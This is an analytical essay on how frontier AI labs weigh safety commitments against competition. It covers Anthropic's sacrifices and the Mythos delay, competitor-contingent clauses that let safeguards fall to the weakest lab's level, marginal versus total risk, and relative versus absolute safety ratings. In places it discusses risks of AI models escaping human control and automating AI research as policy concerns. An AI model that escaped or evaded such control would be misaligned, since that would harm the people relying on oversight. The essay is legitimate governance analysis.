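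Each view has an awkward consequence. Under actualism, the professor seems to escape a duty by being lazy, while under possibilism he ought to accept a job even though everyone knows he will let the author down. Jackson and Pargetter partly answered the complaint about laziness by insisting that he also ought to accept and write. On their view, he does wrong by failing to do both, even though accepting without writing would make things worse.

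A board considering a large computing contract faces a similar choice. These values are invented, and higher is better.

| What the lab does | Value |
|---|---|
| Signs the contract, then slows down when its models become dangerous | 10 |
| Does not sign, and stays behind the frontier | 6 |
| Signs the contract, then races regardless | 2 |

A possibilist tells the board to sign because it could then slow down. An actualist tells it to sign only if it actually would slow down, and otherwise to stay behind, so neither recommends signing and then racing.

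The two sides have less to disagree about once the contract is signed, because nobody can undo the signing. If the lab can still slow down by paying for idle chips or using them for safety research, it should. If slowing down would bankrupt it and hand its models to a more careless owner, racing may be the best option left. The contract can then justify racing today, but the people who signed it are still responsible if they could have foreseen the problem. A new chief executive who inherited the contract would have a much better excuse than Anthropic's founders, who have run the company since 2021 and will control most votes for years.

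Both sides can accept the philosopher Douglas Portmore's view that people should choose among the courses of action they can now ensure they will follow. On this view, a lab that doubts it will follow through on a plan to stop should look for ways to bind itself before it signs contracts. It could negotiate a right to postpone purchases during a safety pause, or give an outside body the power to stop training. If a lab wants credit for planning to stop, its contracts are a good place to look for evidence that it meant to.

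### Amodei's nine sacrifices

Amodei's reply to Calvin listed nine costly decisions from the past year. He pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and some of the decisions may well have been good for business too.

| Decision | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible business reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | The laws bind rivals too |
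| Strict biological safeguards | Customers who find them annoying | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Sales and part of its lead | Avoiding blame for hacking, and preventing distillation |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political hostility | Influence over new laws |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government business and reputation | Keeping the support of staff and some customers |
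| Supporting export controls | Political and commercial friction | Slowing Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control | Lost sales | Making distillation harder |
| Publishing long risk reports and model cards | Staff time and bad publicity | Reassuring customers and regulators |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Shareholders' money | Reputation |

Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence of sacrifice because the controls hurt its competitors. But OpenAI has been withdrawing its support for the same controls, so self-interest did not force every American lab to back them. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of global strategic importance, and that biological risks might soon follow. The essay is also fairly weak evidence of sacrifice, because publishing it may have annoyed opponents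 of regulation but did not require Anthropic to give up any product or customer.

The stock contribution is a large, easily checked financial sacrifice, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up its lead, because a company can donate shares without slowing down. The biological safeguards are better evidence, since Anthropic loses customers when biologists go elsewhere because of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions required substantial sacrifices, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced several of them.

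### What the Mythos delay cost

The safety decision on the list that involved the largest sacrifice may be the delay of Mythos. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

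No outside estimate confirms this. The delay was probably shorter than four months, because any company needs time to test a new model and prepare to sell it. If Anthropic would normally have released the models in April, safety concerns delayed the release by two months. An internal launch plan from February would show what the company had intended.

Anthropic's sales show no obvious damage from the delayed release. If revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter to about $17 billion, it was roughly $12 billion in the second. Kahn gives $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves less than $5 billion for the first quarter. On these figures, revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though most customers could not use Mythos-class models for most of it. An earlier release might have increased revenue further, but only if Anthropic had enough chips to serve the extra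 demand. If it would have added 10% to second-quarter revenue, an invented figure, the delay cost about $1.2 billion in sales. The true cost could be several times higher or close to zero.

It is also uncertain how many months of its lead Anthropic gave up by holding Mythos back. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. That was about eight months after the first Mythos-class models existed, so Anthropic seems to have had a sizeable lead over Chinese developers in this area. Its lead over OpenAI matters more to the claim and is harder to establish. A lab's own researchers can still use a model withheld from customers, and rivals cannot distill a model they can't access, so Anthropic may have kept most of its technical lead while giving up much of its commercial one.

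The decision to wait still looks free, since no law required it and a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales could have released the models sooner with weaker safeguards. But a profit-driven firm that planned further ahead might also have waited, for fear of lawsuits or government action. OpenAI slowed its Astra model over hacking that summer, which suggests that this kind of caution does not depend on Anthropic's mission. Amodei can fairly call the delay a costly choice, but defenders should be careful about counting all of it as something only a safety-motivated lab would have done.

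### Orders from the state

Soon after the June release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This left Anthropic with much less choice than competition from rivals does, because keeping those users would have been illegal, not just expensive. Cutting them off that month therefore shouldn't count against Anthropic as abandoning customers or in its favor as a sacrifice for safety. Anthropic also cut off American users, which the order didn't require. Whether that was a free choice depends on whether it could quickly tell which users were foreign.

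The Pentagon dispute was different because the government punished Anthropic for a choice the company was free to make. Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

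This is some of the best evidence on Amodei's list, because the government imposed the penalty publicly and outsiders need not rely on his estimate of the harm. Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Nolan reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

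The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept a large penalty to keep some of its rules, but not that it would accept an equally large loss to slow down, since refusing a customer's terms does not put a rival ahead in building more capable models.

Anthropic has also tried to change how the state can constrain it. Under its draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. No competitor forced Anthropic to propose this procedure, which is slower than letting the government act before going to court. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. After the Fable order, Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, but it also had a commercial interest in making such orders harder to obtain. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be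 able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

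## Safety commitments that depend on competitors

Governments limit what a lab may release, and each of the three labs also limits itself through a safety framework. In all three frameworks, some safeguards depend on what rivals do. These competitor-contingent clauses build a baseline into each lab's rules, because the lab considers both how dangerous its model is and how much danger the model adds to what rivals have already created.

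### What the labs have written

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, the company would pause. The promise always had an exception, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI trace its history (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

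Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4 (2026), it writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model.

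Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at similar cost, but doesn't commit to delaying development to do so.

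OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, letting the company relax a safeguard if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections (*Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 version). OpenAI must also judge that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

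Google DeepMind called security a collective-action problem in a February 2025 post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that adopting certain protections would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Its rules for accepting risk put this into practice. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere and, unlike OpenAI, doesn't have to do better than its competitors.

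### Marginal risk and total risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, while total risk is the risk from all models together. A model can have low marginal risk because it is safe, or because so many dangerous models are already available that one more adds little risk.

Suppose three labs each offer a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker tries all three and needs help from only one. In this invented example, each model independently has a 5% chance of giving the necessary help if its safeguards are strong and an 80% chance if they are weak. The table shows what happens when the third lab releases a model with weak safeguards.

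| The other two models | Attacker's chance of getting help without the third model | With it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 9.8% | 82.0% | 72.2 points |
| One strong, one weak | 81.0% | 96.2% | 15.2 points |
| Both weak | 96.0% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

The third model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk falls from 72 points to 3 as the other labs become more careless. When all three models are weak, each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely help, much as each of Parfit's two gunmen could say that holding his fire would not have saved the victim.

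The argument is much less convincing for models that might escape human control, because one model's escape doesn't make another's harmless. If each of three models has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 5.9%. Withdrawing one model cuts this to 4.0%, which removes nearly all of the risk that model posed. Google's rules partly reflect this difference. When Google decides whether a model is too open to misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It does not list this consideration for releasing models that could automate AI research, although it still allows their security to match that of similar models.

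Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But its race-to-the-top strategy depends on being able to change how its rivals behave. If it can, some of the risk they pose is avoidable, and Anthropic would be wrong to treat all of it as fixed when deciding whether to relax its safety commitments.

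### How safeguards fall to the lowest level

Suppose three labs hold their safeguards at levels 8, 6 and 3, where a higher number means more protection. If each lab may match the weakest, the first two can drop to 3 without breaking a rule. If the third lab later falls to 2, the others may do the same, but if it improves to 5, they don't have to raise their safeguards.

Once one lab weakens its safeguards, it also becomes easier for a second to defend doing the same. In the biological weapons example, two models with strong safeguards and one with weak safeguards give the attacker an 82% chance. That chance rises by about 14 percentage points if one of the stronger labs weakens its safeguards, but by only 3 more if the other follows. OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing the overall risk would therefore probably stop it from weakening its safeguards first, but might let it do so second.

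Other rules change where the labs end up.

| Rule for the first two labs | First lab (starts at 8) | Second lab (starts at 6) | Third lab (starts at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May match the weakest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Must stay one level above the weakest | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| May not go below a fixed floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Must announce any cut, at a cost of $40 million | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Need an outside reviewer's permission to cut | 6 | 6 | 3 |

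Requiring a lab to stay some margin above the weakest lab, as OpenAI's clause does, slows the decline in safety standards but does not stop it, because the required standard falls with the weakest lab's. A fixed minimum standard stops the decline, but one that is high enough for today's models may be too low for next year's, and a company that set its own minimum can change it.

Public notice discourages cuts by making them embarrassing. In the table's example, each level a lab gives up saves it $10 million, and announcing a cut costs it $40 million in lost customers and staff. The first lab saves $50 million by dropping five levels, so it goes ahead. The second would save only $30 million, so it stays at level 6. If an announcement costs the same whatever the size of the cut, notice deters small cuts better than large ones. The cost may also fall after the first announcement, since the next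 lab can point to a precedent.

Under outside review, how far a lab may drop depends on what the reviewer finds. In the table, the reviewer finds that two of the first lab's eight levels have become pointless, because the third lab's carelessness lets attackers get the same help there. Every other level still protects someone. The first lab is allowed to drop to 6, and the second must stay where it is. A reviewer who can only comment constrains a lab no more than a public notice does.

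None of these rules applies to the third lab, so none of them raises it above level 3. Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards is unusual because it pushes a lab to strengthen its own. If the third lab made the same promise and were able to keep it, it would aim for level 8.

### What each framework contains

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | No, only a margin over the rival | No, security may match that of similar models |
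| Public notice | Published risk reports must explain its reasoning | Yes, for any relaxation | Not a condition of matching |
| Outside review | Required in narrow cases, without a veto | Testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Outside experts where needed |

Anthropic promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain protections at least as strong as a set called ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous requests, limits on access and defences against theft. It makes no equally firm promise about models that could automate AI research. For those it lists projects it will carry out, such as logging and analysing all its critical development work, but it says it cannot guarantee the resulting level of safety on its own. The board can also change the policy after consulting the company's trust, though Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes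 effect.

If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. It has promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These requirements are useful because they prevent a low marginal risk from obscuring a high total risk.

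An outside review of the report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" when there is no outside review.

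OpenAI has the clearest rule on giving notice when it relaxes safeguards, but the rule may not always apply. OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard for a new model without OpenAI formally relaxing anything. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that Google issued a press release for every version of its framework except the latest.

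### The labs' defence

Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

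The claim that one lab stopping alone would leave the total risk unchanged is nearly right for misuse when rivals' safeguards are weak. In the example, withdrawing one of three weak models cuts the attacker's chance of success only from 99.2% to 96.0%. The claim is wrong for loss of control, unless rivals respond by becoming faster or more careless. Anthropic worries most about losing the lead, and whether the claim holds for that risk depends on how far behind a pause would leave the company.

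Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Yet by Amodei's account, Mythos already gave the company a lead of several months. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead applies only to models that could automate AI research, so it did not cover Mythos, at least not for its hacking abilities. Anthropic held the model back anyway, so it can be cautious without a rule that requires it. But its rules required less of it at a time when, by its own account, it had room to do more.

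Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also report Anthropic's complaint that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

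Their most useful observation is that the starting point has moved. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. On the invented scale, suppose the old policy promised level 8 but let Anthropic fall to 3, while the new one guarantees 5. If q is the chance that Anthropic would have used the old exception, the expected level under the old policy was

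8 × (1 − q) + 3 × q = 8 − 5q

which is below 5 only if q is more than 60%. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, which helps explain why the loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others. Someone who trusted the promise has much more reason to object.

### The critics' case

Many people did trust the promise. One critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The exception to the promise was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that breaking the commitments openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's conduct in February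 2026, but it doesn't justify how the company had let people understand the policy before then.

Reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index were harsher, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat their grades with some caution, but anyone can check the change in Anthropic's wording.

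One example is the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic once planned to make a formal case for safety when a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3 replaced this with a much higher threshold. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady overall, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which is hard to define. That reason is reasonable, but each revision also postponed the point at which the strictest requirements apply.

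Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its risk reports. The ratchet would then apply to the frameworks themselves. If Anthropic's first framework helped others to spread, this could undo some of that good. They suggest inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

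### Getting everyone to move at once

If each lab will pause only when the others do, none will start a pause, even if all of them sincerely favour one. The leading labs support a pause on that condition, but the institute noted in July that they had not said what would trigger one or who would decide. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their own work without waiting for an agreement, though only for weeks at a time.

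On 30 November, Altman and Brockman returned to Pachocki's idea of common limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They left open both the first threshold and the evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the ratchet example, common limits would set a floor for all three labs, and only a floor that covers all three would raise the third lab's standards.

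Someone would have to enforce that floor. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Without such methods, a reviewer might be unable to tell whether a competitor's safeguards were at level 3 or level 5, and a lab that wanted to relax its own safeguards would have an incentive to argue for level 3.

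## Relative and absolute scoring: the lesson of ESG ratings

Rating agencies have long scored companies on conduct that is hard to measure, and each has had to choose what to compare a company with. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings combine matters such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence into one score. Investors use the scores to pick shares, and some lenders tie interest rates to them.

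Best-in-class scoring rates a company against its peers, while absolute scoring rates it against a fixed standard. People who argue about AI labs switch between the two without noticing. Anthropic made a best-in-class claim when it said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The critics who signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" were making an absolute claim.

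### How the two kinds of score work

MSCI, a financial data company, gives companies letter ratings from AAA to CCC that show how each compares with others in its industry. Its competitor Sustainalytics describes its ESG Risk Rating as absolute, so a given score should mean the same for a bank as for a mine. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) explains that the Sustainalytics rating covers both the risks a company could manage but hasn't and the risks nobody in its business could manage.

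MSCI's letters also start from an absolute score. Sayani and Kaplan (2020), in *Comparing Risk and Performance for Absolute and Relative ESG Scores*, a study published by MSCI, describe how the company converts one into the other. Analysts first score a company from 0 to 10 on the issues that matter financially in its industry, and take a weighted average. MSCI then stretches the range of averages within each industry to fill the whole scale. In their example, nearly every company in an industry scores between 2.9 and 8.1, so

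industry-relative score = 10 × (absolute score − 2.9) / (8.1 − 2.9)

A company with an absolute score of 5.5 gets a relative score of 5. The same company would get a 10 in a hypothetical riskier industry where absolute scores run from 1.5 to 5.5, and a 2 in a hypothetical cleaner one where they run from 4.5 to 9.5.

A best-in-class score is useful to someone who has already decided to buy shares in an oil company and wants the best-run one, or to an engineer choosing between frontier labs. But it can mislead anyone who takes a 10 to mean "safe", because the best company in a dangerous industry also gets a 10.

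An absolute score is better for judging total danger. Sayani and Kaplan compared the top and bottom fifths of more than 1,600 companies between 2010 and 2019. By absolute score, the bottom fifth were 2.0 times as likely as the top fifth to lose at least 30% of their share price within three years, compared with 1.75 times by industry-relative score. For losses of at least 50%, the figures were 2.6 and 2.1. The industry-relative score was better at identifying profitable companies. The differences were modest, and neither score was consistently better at predicting trouble with a company's bonds.

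Absolute scores mislead in other ways. A property company can look virtuous mainly because little can go wrong in its business. On MSCI's absolute scale, a company facing very high risks can't get a 10 on an issue, however well it manages them. That seems right for a frontier lab too, since good management doesn't remove all the danger of building a model that might escape control. But if every lab scores 1 or 2, the scores don't help the engineer much in choosing which to join.

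A fixed standard can also measure the wrong thing. MSCI scores companies on problems that could hurt their finances. For an AI lab, those may be quite different from the problems that could hurt everyone else.

### Tesla and Exxon

The best-known dispute over best-in-class scoring concerns the S&P 500 ESG Index, a list of large American companies that meet certain ESG criteria. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Tesla Not an Automatic Addition to the S&P 500 ESG Index* (2020) sets out the rules. S&P first excludes the worst-scoring quarter of each industry group worldwide. It then ranks the remaining American companies within each group and selects from the top down, aiming for about 75% of the group's market value. The index therefore includes oil companies by design, and Exxon competes for a place only with other energy companies.

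Tesla joined the S&P 500 ESG Index in May 2021 with a score of 22 out of 100, the lowest of the five companies in its group. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Tesla's Standing in the S&P 500 ESG Index* (2021) explains that Tesla was added more for its size than its sustainability. The other four companies made up only 25% of the group's market value, and adding Tesla brought the index's coverage to 100%, which is closer to the 75% target.

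A year later S&P removed Tesla, although its score had barely changed. Other carmakers had improved, and Tesla had fallen into the bottom quarter of the industry worldwide. For example, suppose there are eight carmakers and S&P excludes the bottom two. If the three lowest scores are 10, 18 and 22, the company scoring 22 stays in. If the company scoring 18 then improves to 25, S&P excludes the company scoring 22 instead.

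When S&P dropped Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index but kept Exxon, Elon Musk called ESG "a scam". Hetzner (2022), in *Musk claims S&P 'lost their integrity' after Tesla gets booted*, reports that S&P said Tesla had "fallen behind its peers". S&P also mentioned claims of racial discrimination at Tesla's Fremont factory and the company's handling of an investigation into deaths linked to its Autopilot system. ESG Today's *Tesla Removed from S&P 500 ESG Index* adds that the lack of a low-carbon strategy held down Tesla's score. So Tesla was near the bottom because of its own conduct, and it dropped out that year because its peers had improved.

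Musk was right that an index that includes Exxon but not Tesla is a strange guide to which company is better for the climate, but S&P had never compared the two.

Tesla may have caused some of its own fall, because its success pushed other carmakers towards electric cars, which could have raised their scores. No one has shown how much this mattered, but a successful race to the top would shrink Anthropic's lead in the same way.

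Tesla returned to the index in May 2023, in the same reshuffle that removed Exxon. *Tesla returns to S&P 500 ESG index with more environmental disclosures* (Kerber, 2023) reports that Tesla had published more about physical climate risks and its suppliers. S&P was still reviewing the discrimination claims. Tesla therefore improved its score at least partly by disclosing more, whether or not it had changed how it ran its factories.

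S&P later renamed the index the "Scored & Screened" index to help customers comply with European guidelines on fund names. Sanchez (2025) confirmed that the method was unchanged. In April 2025, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) announced Tesla's removal again, this time without giving a reason. The next year, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) removed Exxon, which had been readmitted, along with General Motors and Meta. It did not readmit Tesla. Anyone who judged Tesla by its membership in the index would have changed their verdict four times between 2021 and 2025.

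### Why ESG raters disagree

Agencies often give the same company very different scores. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of them and split their disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%).** Agencies judge the same thing by different evidence. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits.
- **Scope (38%).** Agencies cover different things. One might count lobbying and another ignore it.
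- **Weight (6%).** Agencies give the same things different importance.

If AI ratings are similar, arguing about how much security should count will settle less than agreeing on how to measure it.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored the company in particular categories. The same could happen with AI labs. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. It may be better in most of these areas, or reviewers who already thought well of it may have given it the benefit of the doubt.

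Kim and colleagues studied how agencies disagree because they choose different peers for the same company, which matters especially for best-in-class scoring. Refinitiv classes British American Tobacco as a food and drink company, while MSCI and S&P class it as a tobacco company. But S&P's tobacco group had only nine companies in 2014, while MSCI's had 36. A cigarette maker could score badly when compared with food companies but fairly well when compared with other cigarette makers.

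To estimate how much peer groups matter, they rebuilt Refinitiv's and S&P's scores for greenhouse gas emissions from the raw figures for 2020 to 2022, then removed the differences between the two agencies one at a time.

| What the two agencies share | Variation in scores due to disagreement about whole industries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.09% |
| Refinitiv's formula | 1.00% |
| Refinitiv's formula and its peer groups | 0.11% |

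Using the same peer groups removed 0.89 of the original 3.09 percentage points, or just under 30%. That share is large, but the original figure was small because the agencies disagreed much more about individual companies than about whole industries. The 30% is also rough, since the rebuilt S&P scores correlated only moderately (0.74) with the real ones. Still, the experiment shows that two agencies can disagree simply because they chose different peers.

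All four agencies in the wider study, including Sustainalytics, compared companies with others in their industry. Kim and colleagues tested Sustainalytics's older rating, so this doesn't prove that its absolute score is also relative. But they note that Sustainalytics accounts for the risks typical of a company's subindustry, so even an agency with a fixed scale must decide what business a company is in.

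Best-in-class scoring is tempting because an agency that uses it doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. Refinitiv acknowledges in its guide, which Kim and colleagues quote, that it "does not presume to define what ‘good’ looks like". People who rate AI labs face the same temptation, since nobody knows exactly how safe a lab needs to be.

### Nine AI companies on two scales

The Future of Life Institute tries to resist that temptation. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (a company's preparation for the most extreme risks). They graded each company in each area from A+, worth 4.3 points, to F, worth 0, against what the institute calls "absolute performance standards". The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then across the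 six areas.

The last column below, which is not the institute's, rescales the scores as MSCI does, with the lowest company at 0 and the highest at 10.

| Company | Grade | Score | Best-in-class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 8.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 7.2 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 2.3 |
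| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.0 |

Anthropic gets a C+ on one scale and a perfect 10 on the other for the same conduct. Someone choosing which of the nine to work for might reasonably look at the 10, but the C+ is the score to use when deciding whether any of them should be building superintelligence.

Meta's position shows how much a best-in-class verdict depends on the choice of peers. Its score of 1.32 is below the 1.39 average of the eight companies other than Mistral. Including Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition, lowers the average to 1.27 and puts Meta above it, though Meta's grade is a D+ either way. Similarly, OpenAI is a full point above the average of all nine companies but slightly below the top three's average of 2.32.

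Changes in rank can mislead too. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth. Its own grade improved, but xAI, which had been fourth, fell from a D to an F.

Letter grades also cause some confusion. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B−, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D−, so a reader who sees only the letters could mistake a tiny change in score next year for a real improvement.

### Whether the reviewers grade on a curve

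It is hard to judge each of nine files independently of the others. A mediocre safety plan probably looks better after several terrible ones. In its own summary, the institute often compares companies, praising Anthropic's "comparatively detailed" framework and calling Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

The institute also chose its indicators partly because companies visibly differ on them. It leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. This approach is sensible for comparing companies, but it weakens the claim to an absolute standard. If all nine companies had terrible security and didn't disclose it, their grades might not reflect it.

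Missing information may also lead reviewers to judge companies as a group. Kim and colleagues found that agencies' disagreements about whole industries explained 14.8% of the variation in scores for private companies, compared with 4.7% for public ones. They think agencies rely more on industry averages when a company discloses little. The sample included only 65 private companies, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But four of the nine AI companies did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulations.

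However, the grades for existential safety are good evidence that the reviewers did not grade fully on a curve. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. A full curve would have given at least one company an A. The reviewers evidently had some idea of adequate preparation that none of the nine came close to meeting.

A simple experiment could show how much comparison affects the grades. The institute could give some reviewers only Meta's file and others all nine. It could also add a file for an invented company with much better practices than Anthropic's. If this lowered Anthropic's grade, the reviewers would be grading partly on a curve.

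Even an absolute standard reflects somebody's views. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A company that disagrees with the policy can lose credit even if its models are very safe. Berg and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "scope", and more careful grading won't remove it.

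### A rating that asks yes-or-no questions

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index relies much less on its graders' judgement. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers checked 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each developer disclosed about a leading model, such as where its training data came from, and gave one point for each yes. Adding another company can't change a developer's score, and graders have less room to reward a company they already admire.

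Meta came first in that edition with 54 points. OpenAI got 48 and Anthropic 36, almost the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. The two are three years apart, and many policies changed in between, but much of the difference probably comes from what each one measures. Meta had released its model's weights and a lot of information about them, which counts as transparency whether or not releasing the weights was safe.

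Clear questions also make it easier for a developer to raise its rating without becoming safer. The average score rose from 37 to 58 by May 2024, after developers began sending reports about their own models to Stanford. Some of the information was new and useful, but as with Tesla's disclosures in 2023, a better score didn't necessarily mean better conduct.

Agreement between ratings can also be misleading. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings. The institute's reviewers do their own scoring, but if both organisations rank Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two ratings built separately.

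### Rules for rating AI labs

A rating organisation should publish both an absolute score and a best-in-class score, and say which decisions each is for. The absolute score keeps the best of a bad group from looking safe, and the best-in-class score makes it easier for employees and customers to reward the company that does most. Neither score measures whether the world would be better off without a lab, since even a lab with an A could have sped up its rivals.

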